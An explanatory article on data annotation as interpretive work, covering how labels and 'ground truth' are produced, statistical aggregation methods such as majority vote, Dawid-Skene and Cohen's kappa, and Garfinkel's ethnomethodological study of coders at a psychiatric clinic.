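# Ethnographic studies of data annotation as situated interpretive work

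## How data annotation works and what "ground truth" means

Data annotation is the work of assigning labels, ratings or other judgments to data so that engineers can use the data to train or test a machine learning system. Such a system learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and for many purposes the examples need answers attached, such as "this photograph contains a pedestrian", "this comment is toxic" or "this reply is better than that one". A label is the recorded judgment on one item. An annotator is a person who assigns labels, though their job title may be rater, labeller, data worker or AI trainer.

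Products that look automatic depend on people who label data. Labellers made it possible for self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians and for chatbots to write natural-sounding sentences, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Before a system can learn to write an autopsy report, people have to sort and annotate thousands of items. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), someone usually formulates a task, develops a scheme of labels to represent "ground truth", and has the scheme applied to the data. Mostly, small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write the schemes and other people, often in poorer countries, apply them.

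### From the client's order to the trained model

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a camera on a test car photographs a pickup with a camper shell. The client (the company or researcher who orders the labels) is building driving software and wants every vehicle sorted into "car", "truck", "bus" or "other". These four categories suit the client's purposes, but a list of nine could fit the same photograph just as well.

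Someone then writes the guidelines, which tell annotators what labels exist and when to use them. Choices that look clerical can matter at this stage. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and draws on interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams. One interviewee had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotyping and had to decide whether to label each sentence or a longer exchange. Coders agreed more often on longer units, but a remark made three times in an exchange then counted only once, even though repetition affects listeners. Another interviewee was preparing websites' terms of service for crowdworkers to rate for clarity. Removing the formatting code would lose the bold type and font sizes, but the text would be hard to read with the code left in.

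The photograph now goes to annotators. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that organisations either have their own staff label data or hire an outside company that provides supervisors, labellers and quality control. An annotator draws a box around the pickup and has to pick a category. The guidelines may have a rule for pickups but none for camper shells. The annotator can decide alone, ask a supervisor, or copy a colleague's label for a similar vehicle.

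Reviewers check some of the results and send back what they think is wrong. They may compare the annotator's answers with "gold labels", which are answers, often from experts, that the team treats as correct for a subset of items. Labelling companies also look for annotators whose pattern of labels differs from the rest and retrain them, which *Countering Privacy Nihilism* calls "consistency monitoring". In the paper's example, companies have annotators sort a client's photographs of people using a fixed list of races ("White", "Hispanic", "African American", "Asian", "Indian" or "Ambiguous"). Retraining can make the annotators consistent with one another, but it can't establish that the list is a sensible way to classify faces.

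Several people may label the same item, typically about three in large projects, according to the course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026). If two annotators choose "truck" and one chooses "car", a majority vote yields "truck". Combining labels like this is called aggregation, and researchers sometimes call the result a "silver label". Unless the team keeps the individual answers, the dataset no longer shows that one annotator chose "car". Three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still had to produce a single label, because the next step in their project needed one.

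The next step is usually training. Software runs the model on the photograph, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the output would be closer to the label next time. It repeats this for a great many items. The engineers keep part of the labelled data out of training, and afterwards they count how often the model's output matches those labels. If the results disappoint them, they may rewrite the guidelines and have the data labelled again.

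### Kinds of task

Sorting vehicles is *labelling* in the narrow sense: identifying things (drawing a box around each person in an image) or categorising them (naming the species of a plant). Harvey and colleagues also count two other kinds of task as annotation. In *evaluation*, the annotator judges an item against a rubric or by preference, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Developers can use such choices to train a second model that scores replies. In *production*, the annotator makes new data, such as a caption for a video.

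These differences affect how reviewers can check the work. A reviewer can overlay two annotators' boxes to see whether they match. But two good captions for the same video may share few words, and two people who prefer different replies may both have followed the instructions. Eckman and colleagues make a related distinction between labelling, where tasks tend to be objective, and "human feedback", where they tend to be subjective. But even identifying a person's skin tone in a photograph, which may seem objective, is among the tasks Harvey and colleagues list as affected by the annotator's own assumptions.

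### Who annotates in 2026

Crowdworkers take small paid tasks from an online platform. One of the first large platforms was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and still runs. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, reports that the workers are independent contractors and that platforms pay them by the task, only if the client approves the result. Early work on aligning chatbots used these workers. For a 2022 study, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired mainly US-based Mechanical Turk workers and later added people from the freelancing site Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which draws on developers' publications, reports that about 68% of these annotators were white and that the researchers chose the most prolific workers without screening them for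 agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

Labelling companies instead employ or contract annotators and sell the labels to clients. Silva names Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama as examples. Silva used public records and press reports to trace at least 30 intermediaries, both companies and platforms, that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many such firms recruit worldwide, and much of the work happens in countries with lower wages.

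The newest large group is domain experts. According to an article from The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, models became good at programming partly because a computer can check whether code works. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. One supplier, Mercor, says it has around 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. Rates can reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), though the work is insecure. The experts have not replaced the lower-paid workforce. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid Kenyan workers still do AI training and content moderation. The groups also overlap, and Silva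 classes Mercor as a crowdwork platform.

Developers use these workers for safety as well as quality. In the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, a document reporting how the models were tested, Anthropic writes that outside platforms supply workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, or trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Specialists judged how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Using the same rubric, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it a score of 0.

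Language models now label data too. A model used as an AI judge grades or labels items in place of a person, and a person often then checks the result. In an example from Eckman and colleagues, a person sees a table that gives a company's 2020 emissions as 533, next to an AI's reading of 523, and has to confirm or correct the AI's figure. This is faster and cheaper than labelling from scratch, but it also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees found that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than humans, but that the errors were often harder to explain. The same paper cites evidence that small changes in a prompt's wording can dramatically alter a model's labels. The client's job therefore stays much the same with an AI judge, since someone still has to write the instructions and decide which answers count as correct.

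### What a score is a score of

In aerial mapping, ground truth is what a surveyor finds by visiting the place in the photograph. In machine learning, where there is often no such place to check, the phrase ordinarily means the labels that engineers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Florian Jaton spent 30 months embedded with AI teams as a scholar and technician. His article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, uses "ground-truthing" for the whole process of building datasets of these labels and using them to design algorithms and vouch for their performance. Harvey and colleagues use "ground truth" more strictly, for the true value of whatever the label is supposed to capture. They add that this value may be unknown or contested, and that a single one may not exist. Teams pay for annotation because they don't already have the true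 value for every item.

A model's test score measures how often its output matches the labels, so it can differ from the model's real accuracy when some labels are wrong. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 test photographs into "truck" and "not truck" and matches the label on 950 of them, for a score of 95%, but 40 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If all 40 are among the 50 mismatches, the model sorted those photographs correctly, and its real accuracy is 99%. If all 40 are among the matches, the model made the same mistakes as the annotators, and its real accuracy is 91%.

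The second possibility is more worrying because training and test labels usually come from the same people working under the same guidelines. A model that has learned their habits will do well on a test that reflects those habits. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five designs of one annotation task. Depending on the design, the share of items labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%, and the share labelled as offensive from 52% to 59%. The accuracy of models trained on the labels also shifted by two or three percentage points.

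Some labels can still be plainly wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that if an annotator marks a photograph of a tree as a strawberry, anyone can see the mistake without knowing the tree's species. Some scores don't depend on labels at all, such as whether a program runs or crashes. But for toxicity, helpfulness or harm, engineers can compare the model only with earlier human judgments, or with an AI judge's imitation of them, so the meaning of a score depends on how people made those judgments.

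### What an ethnographer of annotation does

Ethnographers observe people at length in their own setting and describe how they do things. An ethnographer of annotation sits with annotators for weeks or months (Jaton's 30 months is at the long end) and notes where they hesitate, whom they ask, and what happens when a reviewer returns an item. The ethnographer also interviews annotators, managers and sometimes clients, and reads the guidelines, ideally in successive versions, to compare the written rules with what people did. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have studied their own workplaces together with colleagues. They have access few outsiders could get, but because they choose the issues they find urgent, the collection probably leans towards what is going wrong.

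Interviews alone yield less than observation. Harvey and colleagues held ten hour-long video interviews with people in research roles, all in North America, and they acknowledge that the group is not representative. People in an interview describe what they remember and think worth mentioning, while an observer can also notice things nobody would think to mention, such as a glance at a neighbour's screen.

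Such fieldwork can show mechanisms, such as how the fear of having an item rejected leads an annotator to guess what the reviewer wants. A single well-documented case can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that guidelines alone determine the labels. But it can't establish how common a mechanism is, because one office is not a sample, managers decide which offices a researcher may enter, and people may work differently when observed. A proper sample would be hard to draw because nobody has a full list of the places where annotation happens. Silva notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, and that one commercial database lists almost 500 annotation companies. Measuring how often something happens requires surveys, experiments or label records, which seldom reveal why an annotator chose one label over another.

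Researchers who study annotation disagree about what a label is. Many statisticians and computer scientists treat it as an imperfect measurement of a definite answer, and think better design and more annotators can bring labels closer to that answer. Ethnomethodologists, sociologists who study the practical methods people use to make their activities orderly, hold that a written rule cannot fully determine how it should be applied, so following instructions always takes judgment about the case at hand. Researchers who have worked inside labelling companies argue that clients and managers impose the meaning of labels, and that annotators learn to give the answers that the people paying for them want. Other work, including *The Consensus Trap* (2026), argues that a label reflects the annotator's social position, so a majority vote can present one group's outlook as the truth.

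## The view that labels are imperfect measurements of a definite answer

A patient who blows into a lung-function meter several times will get different readings, because nobody blows in exactly the same way twice. Statisticians call this variation "error", but the University of York's *Measurement in Healthcare Research* points out that the term doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. The readings scatter around a central value, and their average is usually a better estimate of that value than any single reading. On the measurement view, each annotator's label is likewise a fallible reading of the item's answer, so several labels together are better than one.

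This view is most convincing where someone can check the answer without relying on the annotators. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining labels on six datasets that also have expert-confirmed answers. In one of them, CIFAR10H, about 51 crowdworkers had sorted each photograph into one of ten classes. The average annotator was right 94.9% of the time, and the most popular answer was right 99.2% of the time. It is hard to reconcile those figures with the claim that labels are only interpretation.

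Models trained on combined labels can also work well. On a related set of photographs, CIFAR10N, a model trained on the majority label of about three crowdworkers scored 0.914 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The same kind of model trained on the expert-confirmed answers scored 0.933, so the crowd's mistakes lowered the score only slightly. They lowered it more on Dopanim, a set of photographs of animals that closely resemble other species, where the two scores were 0.798 and 0.909.

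### Majority vote

A client can get accurate labels by combining the judgments of people who are individually not very accurate. Suppose three annotators each mark a comment as toxic or acceptable, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one annotator's mistake on a comment doesn't make the others more or less likely to get it wrong. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, the error rate falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows.

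Majority voting improves accuracy only with annotators who are right more than half the time. If three annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. If all three annotators misread the guidelines in the same way and so get the same 20% of comments wrong, the majority is also wrong on those comments. Its accuracy stays at 80%, even with a hundred more annotators who share the misreading. In a milder case, a shared misreading makes all three wrong on 10% of the comments, and they make their other mistakes independently. If each is still right 80% of the time, the majority is right 86.9% of the time, and adding more annotators who share the misreading cannot raise that figure above 90%.

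Real datasets differ in how closely they follow the formula. The average CIFAR10N annotator was right 82.1% of the time, so at least two of three independent annotators should be right on 91.5% of photographs. The actual majority was right on 91.2%. But the crowd did much worse than the formula predicts on RTE, a language task in which ten annotators per item judged whether one statement follows from another. The average annotator was right 83.6% of the time, so ten independent votes should have given the right answer on about 99% of items, but the actual vote was right on 89.3%. Part of the gap could come from the averaging, since an annotator who labelled a handful of items counts as much as one who labelled hundreds. Yet even if only 75% of the individual labels were right, ten independent votes should reach about 95%. Annotators probably tended to make mistakes on the same items, because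 those items were hard or because their "correct" answers are debatable.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. On a set of music clips in the same comparison, the majority was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the average annotator, possibly because weaker annotators cast a large share of the votes.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to weight the votes without knowing the right answers in advance. They applied it to data from five anaesthetists, who had read forms describing 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. There were no true ratings to check these against.

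The model has three unknowns. Each item has a true category, each category makes up some share of all the items, and each annotator has an error table. The table gives, for every true category, the probability that this annotator will choose each possible label. If the researchers knew the true categories, they could fill in the tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could work out the probable categories. They know neither, so they alternate:

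1. Take a provisional answer for each item, commonly the majority label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to fill in the error tables, and count how common each category is.
3. Use the tables and the category shares to calculate, for each item, the probability of each category.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities as the new provisional answers, and stop when the figures barely change.

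Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each category's share of all items by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they did if that category were the true one. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

An example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, shows how this can overturn a majority. They use two unnamed categories, which could just as well be "toxic" and "acceptable". A fifth of all comments are toxic, and three annotators have labelled one comment:

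| Annotator | Marks a toxic comment "toxic" | Marks an acceptable comment "toxic" | Label on this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | toxic |
| Second | 65% | 30% | toxic |
| Third | 90% | 20% | acceptable |

For "toxic", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "acceptable", it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability that the comment is toxic, although two of the three annotators said it was. The probability is low because toxic comments are rare, the first two annotators often label acceptable comments as toxic, and the third seldom misses a toxic comment.

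Even a bad annotator can be informative under this model. Someone who reliably labels acceptable comments toxic and toxic comments acceptable is as informative as someone who is always right, as long as most of the other annotators are sound. An annotator who marks 90% of comments "toxic" regardless of their content adds no information, and their labels cancel out of the calculation.

Dawid and Skene called the alternating procedure "slow but sure". Gao and Zhou later proved in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) that a version of it approaches the true labels at the best possible rate when the model's assumptions hold. Its results on real data are good but uneven. Wullschleger and colleagues found that it raised the F1 of the combined labels from 0.694 to 0.771 on the music clips and from 0.812 to 0.843 on the lookalike animals,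 but did slightly worse than a simple vote on CIFAR10N. It helps most when annotators confuse particular categories. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), where annotators' errors simply followed rules set by the programmer, it beat majority vote by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points with a crowd of expert and mediocre annotators, and by 8.7 to 10.8 points when errors depended on the true category.

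*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the model's assumptions about real annotators. The first is that annotators behave the same way throughout, so nobody learns, tires or changes their mind. The second is that an annotator's answer depends on the item only through its true category, so a veiled insult is as easy to recognise as an open one. The third is that, given the true category, one annotator's errors are independent of another's. The first assumption was already a simplification in 1979, when Dawid and Skene did not model the effect of time even though one anaesthetist had rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

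The model also rests on a more basic assumption, that every item has exactly one true category and that this category is on the list. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), a guide to software for fitting the model, describes the goal as estimating the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". The software can't show whether that condition holds, and it produces a probability for every category on the list either way.

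### Agreement corrected for chance

Most teams use a simpler check, which is to have two or more annotators label the same items and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them. If nearly all comments are acceptable, two people who mark everything "acceptable" without reading it will agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

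Suppose two annotators each flag 20 of 100 comments as toxic and agree on 86. Then both flagged 13, both passed 73, and they disagreed on the other 14. If each had flagged a fifth of the comments at random, they would both have flagged about 4 (0.2 × 0.2) and both passed about 64 (0.8 × 0.8), so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56. Although the annotators agreed on 86% of the comments, they achieved only a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

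Passonneau and Carpenter argue that a high kappa is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. It isn't sufficient because two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If two people get every item wrong on a two-way choice, their kappa is 1. In a collection of texts that one of the two researchers had helped to label for names, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed in error more often than chance would predict.

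Labels can also be accurate without a high kappa, because kappa can be very low when one category dominates. If two annotators each flag 5 of 100 comments as toxic and never flag the same one, they agree on 90 comments, but their kappa is −0.05. If none of the comments was in fact toxic, each annotator labeled 95 of them correctly.

Passonneau and Carpenter argued that poor agreement need not rule out good labels. They used data from a project in which trained students had labeled the senses of 116 words, each in about 1,000 sentences, choosing from the senses listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Passonneau and Carpenter picked 45 of the words at random and had untrained Mechanical Turk workers label them again, with up to 25 labels per sentence. The students' chance-corrected agreement had been below 0.5 on 20 of the 45 words. But by fitting Dawid and Skene's model to the crowd's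 labels, the researchers could assign a sense with more than 99% probability to at least about 80% of the sentences for 42 of the words. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

This is good evidence that a client can do better than hiring a few trained people and reporting their kappa. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the 99% is a probability under the model and depends on the model's assumptions being true. For the verb "meet", the students often chose the sense of meeting a want or need where the crowd preferred satisfying a condition or restriction. The next version of WordNet dropped the crowd's sense. The two groups also split on the noun "date", and there WordNet dropped the students' sense. In both cases, one group's answer had been available only because of how the dictionary happened to divide the word into senses.

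### From agreement to validity

Harvey and colleagues formulate the modern version of the measurement view. They conclude that annotation teams rely too heavily on agreement and should borrow more from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence.

On this account, measurement has four stages. A team first *systematises* its concept by defining it explicitly. "Toxicity" might become "likely to make a reasonable person leave the discussion". The team then *operationalises* the definition by building an instrument to measure the concept. In annotation, the instrument consists of the list of labels, the guidelines and the screen the annotators work on. The annotators *apply* the instrument to each item. Finally, the team *interrogates* the results by asking whether they are reliable and valid.

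A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Agreement between annotators is evidence of one kind of reliability. Suppose the guidelines lead everyone to mark any comment with a swear word as toxic. The annotators will agree almost perfectly, but they will all mislabel a friendly comment that contains one. High agreement can hide this kind of fault in the definition or the instrument. Harvey and colleagues hold that annotators can agree while they misinterpret a concept, share a flawed assumption or read an unclear instruction in the same wrong way.

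Several of their interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement, because they felt that outsiders would not accept the labels without it. There is no settled threshold for a good score, and one review the paper cites counts 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent. This leaves room for coders to produce the agreement figure they need, as some fieldworkers have described.

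Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons that labels go wrong. If the guidelines say that a pickup with a camper shell is a truck and a tired annotator clicks "car", that is *error*. If the guidelines don't mention camper shells, the problem is *ambiguity*, a lack of information in the instructions. If fog hides everything but the headlights, it is *impossibility*, a lack of information in the photograph. *Subjectivity* arises when the label depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or assumptions, as it might if the client asked whether the truck looked threatening. The annotator's *identity* concerns who gives the answer. If a client wants to know which of two replies people prefer and a crowdworker has a chatbot choose, the label is wrong for that purpose whichever reply the chatbot picks.

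All of these except identity can appear in the data as low agreement, but they need different remedies. Retraining can reduce error, but it can't recover what the fog has hidden. Rewriting the guidelines helps with ambiguity. Harvey and colleagues suggest adding a "cannot be labelled" option, which would separate impossible items from ambiguous ones. They also recommend giving annotators the same items again after some time. An annotator who gives the same answer twice, and differs from a colleague both times, is probably applying a different standard, while one whose answers change is more likely to be guessing or to have found the instructions unclear. Teams hardly ever run this check. One interviewee had apparently never heard of the idea ("Like, check over your own work?"), and a study that Harvey and colleagues cite found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of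 language-technology research report it.

Testing validity is harder, and the paper describes several partial tests. Nearly all the interviewees looked through a sample of labels to check whether they seemed right, but they did not write up the results. A team can also check whether its labels carry information they shouldn't. In some widely used language datasets, researchers found that a model could predict which annotator had written an example, so the data captured personal habits along with the intended skill. Some interviewees thought labels were valid if they produced an accurate model. But such a model may only have learned the annotators' habits, and it may predict something other than what they labelled. In one project, annotators labelled the emotional states of people on video from moment to moment, based on their faces, but practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could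 predict if a person was generally sad.

Harvey and colleagues hold a more modest version of this view than the one behind majority vote. They allow that a single ground truth may not exist, but ask for a concept defined clearly enough that people can argue about whether the labels fit it. For subjective tasks, they propose better instructions and a refined set of labels. These remedies make sense when a client wants to know whether a comment breaks a particular rule. They make less sense when the client wants to know whether people find a comment offensive, because instructions that make everyone answer alike would remove the differences the client was asking about.

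### When annotators share their mistakes

Fieldwork challenges the assumption that annotators err independently more than any other, and its failure is often impossible to detect from the labels alone. In the earlier example, three annotators share a misreading of 20% of the comments. If they make no other mistakes, they agree on every comment, so their kappa is 1. Dawid and Skene's procedure, starting from the majority label, will give each of them an error table with no errors and treat every label as practically certain. Yet a fifth of the labels are wrong, and only an outside check can reveal this, such as gold labels from someone who does not share the misreading.

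Models that estimate each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability can deal with part of the problem, because they allow mistakes to cluster on the hard items. Wullschleger and colleagues tested several, and models of this kind gave the best labels on four of the six datasets, though by small margins. But they also start from the majority vote, and they cannot detect an item that most people misunderstand in the same way.

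Even careful coders can misunderstand a concept in this way. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives the example of coders who label political speeches as pro-immigration or not. If they count a speech as pro-immigration only when the speaker both values immigrants and wants less restrictive policies, their labels may not match the researchers' definition. In that case, every coder who reads the concept this way will mislabel the same kind of speech, such as one that praises immigrants but says nothing about policy.

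AI annotators' errors may be no more independent than people's. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models using Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes that annotators' errors are independent. But language models learn from overlapping text, so they may well make the same mistakes. The researchers started the procedure from 400 human labels, which gave it some information from outside the two models.

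Annotators in a labelling company consult supervisors, copy colleagues and are retrained if their labels stand out, all of which makes their labels less independent. These practices raise agreement, and may well raise accuracy too if the supervisor knows what the client wants. But when three annotators follow one supervisor's ruling on camper shells, their labels are closer to a single judgment recorded three times. The finished dataset rarely shows where this happened, so someone who later applies the majority-vote formula will count those labels as three independent votes.

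## The view that following instructions always takes situated judgment

When an annotator has to ask a supervisor how to label a camper shell, a team that treats labels as measurements will usually add a line to the guidelines. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that adding lines would never end such questions. He argued that anyone following an instruction has to work out what it means for the case at hand, using knowledge that nobody has written down.

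Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of how people make their activities orderly. Ethnomethodologists, as Lehn explains in *Ethnomethodology* (2017), think rules are too general to define what anyone does in a particular situation, whereas sociologists had commonly explained orderly behaviour by shared norms and conventions. The founding text is Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Its first chapter, later published in Portuguese as *O que é etnometodologia?* (2009), includes a study of two people doing what would now count as data annotation.

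### Coding the clinic's records

Garfinkel and several colleagues wanted to know how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA chose which applicants to treat. They drew a tree diagram of the stages an applicant might pass through: first contact, intake interview, psychological testing, intake conference, treatment and discharge. They called each path through the tree a "career" and hoped to learn which features of the patients, the staff and their interactions were associated with each one.

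The evidence came from the clinic's application forms and case folders, so nearly all of it was the staff's account of their own work. Two graduate students in sociology went through 1,582 folders and used the contents to fill in a coding sheet. In annotation terms, each folder was an item, the students were annotators, and the coding instructions were the guidelines.

The researchers planned an ordinary reliability check to measure how often the two coders agreed with each other and with their own earlier coding. By the usual reasoning, high agreement would justify treating the entries as a record of what had happened at the clinic. But such a check compares only the final answers, and Garfinkel wanted to know how the coders reached them.

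Early work had shown that the coders relied on what they knew about how the clinic operated, which was what their coding was supposed to reveal. They consulted this knowledge most deliberately when they wanted to be sure that they had coded "what really happened", whether or not the folder was ambiguous. Garfinkel therefore redesigned the check so that it still produced the usual agreement figures but also let the researchers study how the coders got from a folder to an entry. The researchers assumed that whatever a coder did was a correct move in some "game" of coding, and tried to work out what the game was rather than judge whether the coder was right or wrong.

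Medical records are hard to read without inside knowledge because doctors write them for colleagues. Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, describes research by Christian Heath and Paul Luff on British doctors who refused to give up their written records for an expensive new computer system. A typical entry had two or three lines for the complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment. A doctor put the complaint in quotation marks to show colleagues that they need not take it seriously. If the entry had a trivial treatment, no diagnosis and a referral to a social worker, other doctors could infer that the patient was mentally unstable. A coder who didn't know these habits could copy every word correctly and still misreport what the doctor thought.

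### "Et cetera", "unless", "let it pass" and "factum valet"

Garfinkel named four "ad hoc" considerations that the coders used to make the instructions fit the folders, and he called their use "ad hocing". The examples below are hypothetical.

A coder uses "et cetera" to extend a rule to cases its writer didn't list. Suppose the instructions define psychological testing as either of two named tests, and a folder contains the results of a third. The coder ticks "psychological testing" anyway, assuming the writer meant those two tests and others like them.

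Coders use "unless" in the opposite way, to add an exception that the writer of the instructions left out. The instructions might define an intake interview as an applicant's first meeting with a clinician. If that meeting lasted only a minute because the clinician just came out to say that the appointment had been moved, the coder wouldn't count it as an intake interview.

A coder who decides to "let it pass" leaves an ambiguity unresolved and carries on. For example, a note might read "discussed at conf." without identifying the conference. The coder records it as the intake conference because it probably was, the rest of the folder makes sense on that assumption, and there are hundreds of folders left to code.

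Garfinkel used the Latin phrase *factum valet*, roughly "the deed stands", for an action that a rule forbids but that people treat as correct once someone has done it. For example, coders might have instructions to use only the staff's notes, but one takes a discharge date from a letter by the patient's sister. The date fits everything else in the folder, so the coder leaves it on the sheet.

An annotator sorting vehicles could do all of these things in a morning. Most managers would regard them as lapses or as evidence that the guidelines need work, and Garfinkel acknowledged that researchers usually did too. He compared this complaint to wishing the walls of a building were gone so that one could see what was holding up the roof. The coders needed the ad hoc considerations to recognise what the instructions referred to. When they tried to give the instructions a definite meaning without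 these considerations, they became confused.

Garfinkel found similar habits at the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, whose staff helped the coroner classify doubtful deaths. They chose from the legally possible combinations of four labels: natural death, accident, suicide and homicide. They had to decide using only what the dead person had left behind, such as notes and medicine bottles, and what other people remembered or had heard. As they investigated, they also considered who might later use or challenge the label. Garfinkel described a routine investigation as one that everyone knew was incomplete and that nobody asked the investigator to justify. An annotator labeling a vehicle in a foggy photograph is in much the same position.

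### Why the results were circular

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem with the clinic study. Suppose that 60 of 100 folders contain a note of an intake conference. Another 30 have no such note, but the patients were later treated. The coder believes that the clinic never treats anyone without a conference, so they tick the box for those 30 as well. The coding sheets show 90 conferences, but if the staff skipped the conference for 20 of those 30 patients, the true figure is 70.

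The researchers would then report that the clinic nearly always follows its procedure, based partly on the coder's belief that it does. A second coder with the same belief would tick the same 90 boxes, giving perfect agreement and a kappa of 1.

Garfinkel concluded that if coders can't use the instructions without first seeing the folders as products of an orderly clinic, a critic can always argue that the results are a persuasive way of describing the clinic as orderly, whatever its actual order. He wrote that he had not yet seen a defensible answer to this argument. He suggested reading coding instructions as a "grammar of rhetoric", which lets staff with different interests discuss the clinic in impersonal, scientific-sounding terms. The coded results would then be part of the clinic's business, and its actual order would still need to be described.

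A researcher could partly avoid this circularity by sitting in on intake conferences for six months and counting them. They would still need unwritten knowledge to recognize an intake conference, but they would not have to assume that every treated patient had one, which is the assumption that inflated the count. How much circularity matters therefore depends on which background knowledge the coder uses and what question the data is supposed to answer. Annotators who expect new accounts to post spam may still produce a usable spam filter, but their labels would be poor evidence on whether new accounts post more spam than old ones.

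### The argument from rules

Garfinkel watched two coders in one clinic, which is a small basis for the claim that coding always involves ad hoc judgment. The general claim depends on an argument about rules, which runs through the ethnomethodological literature and can be set out in steps:

1. Before someone can apply a rule to a case, they have to decide whether the case is one that the rule covers.
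2. The writer of the rule can't list everything that might affect this decision.
3. The writer can add another rule about when to apply the original one, but people then have to decide whether the new rule covers the case, and its writer can't list everything that might affect that decision either.
4. More rules would extend the series without ending it. Yet people apply rules all the time, mostly without hesitating.
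5. So at some point they must be relying on something other than a further rule, namely a practice they have learned.

Garfinkel borrowed an example from Helmer and Rescher's work on generalisations in history to support the claim that nobody can list all the conditions. A statement about eighteenth-century sailing tactics holds only given the state of naval guns at the time. The guns depended on metalworking, which depended on metallurgy and mining, and so on. A historian can indicate such conditions in general terms but can't list them all. When an exception turns up, the historian explains it by pointing to a condition that nobody had thought to mention, much as a coder does with "unless".

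Garfinkel also had students try to spell out everything in an ordinary conversation. They wrote what two people had said on the left side of a sheet and what the two had understood on the right. In one example, a husband tells his wife that their four-year-old son has put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up, and she asks whether he took the boy to the record store. She has worked out that they parked somewhere, and she knows that her husband had been to that store. The students filled in the left side easily. But each time they explained something on the right, Garfinkel asked for more precision, and their explanations raised new matters that needed explaining. They eventually told him the task was impossible.

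In another exercise, 23 students asked friends and relatives to clarify ordinary remarks. When one woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, a student asked what she meant, and she replied with some hostility that "a flat tire is a flat tire". People evidently expect others to fill in what they leave unsaid, and they take offence when someone refuses to. This evidence comes from conversation, though, and people who write guidelines try much harder than speakers to be explicit.

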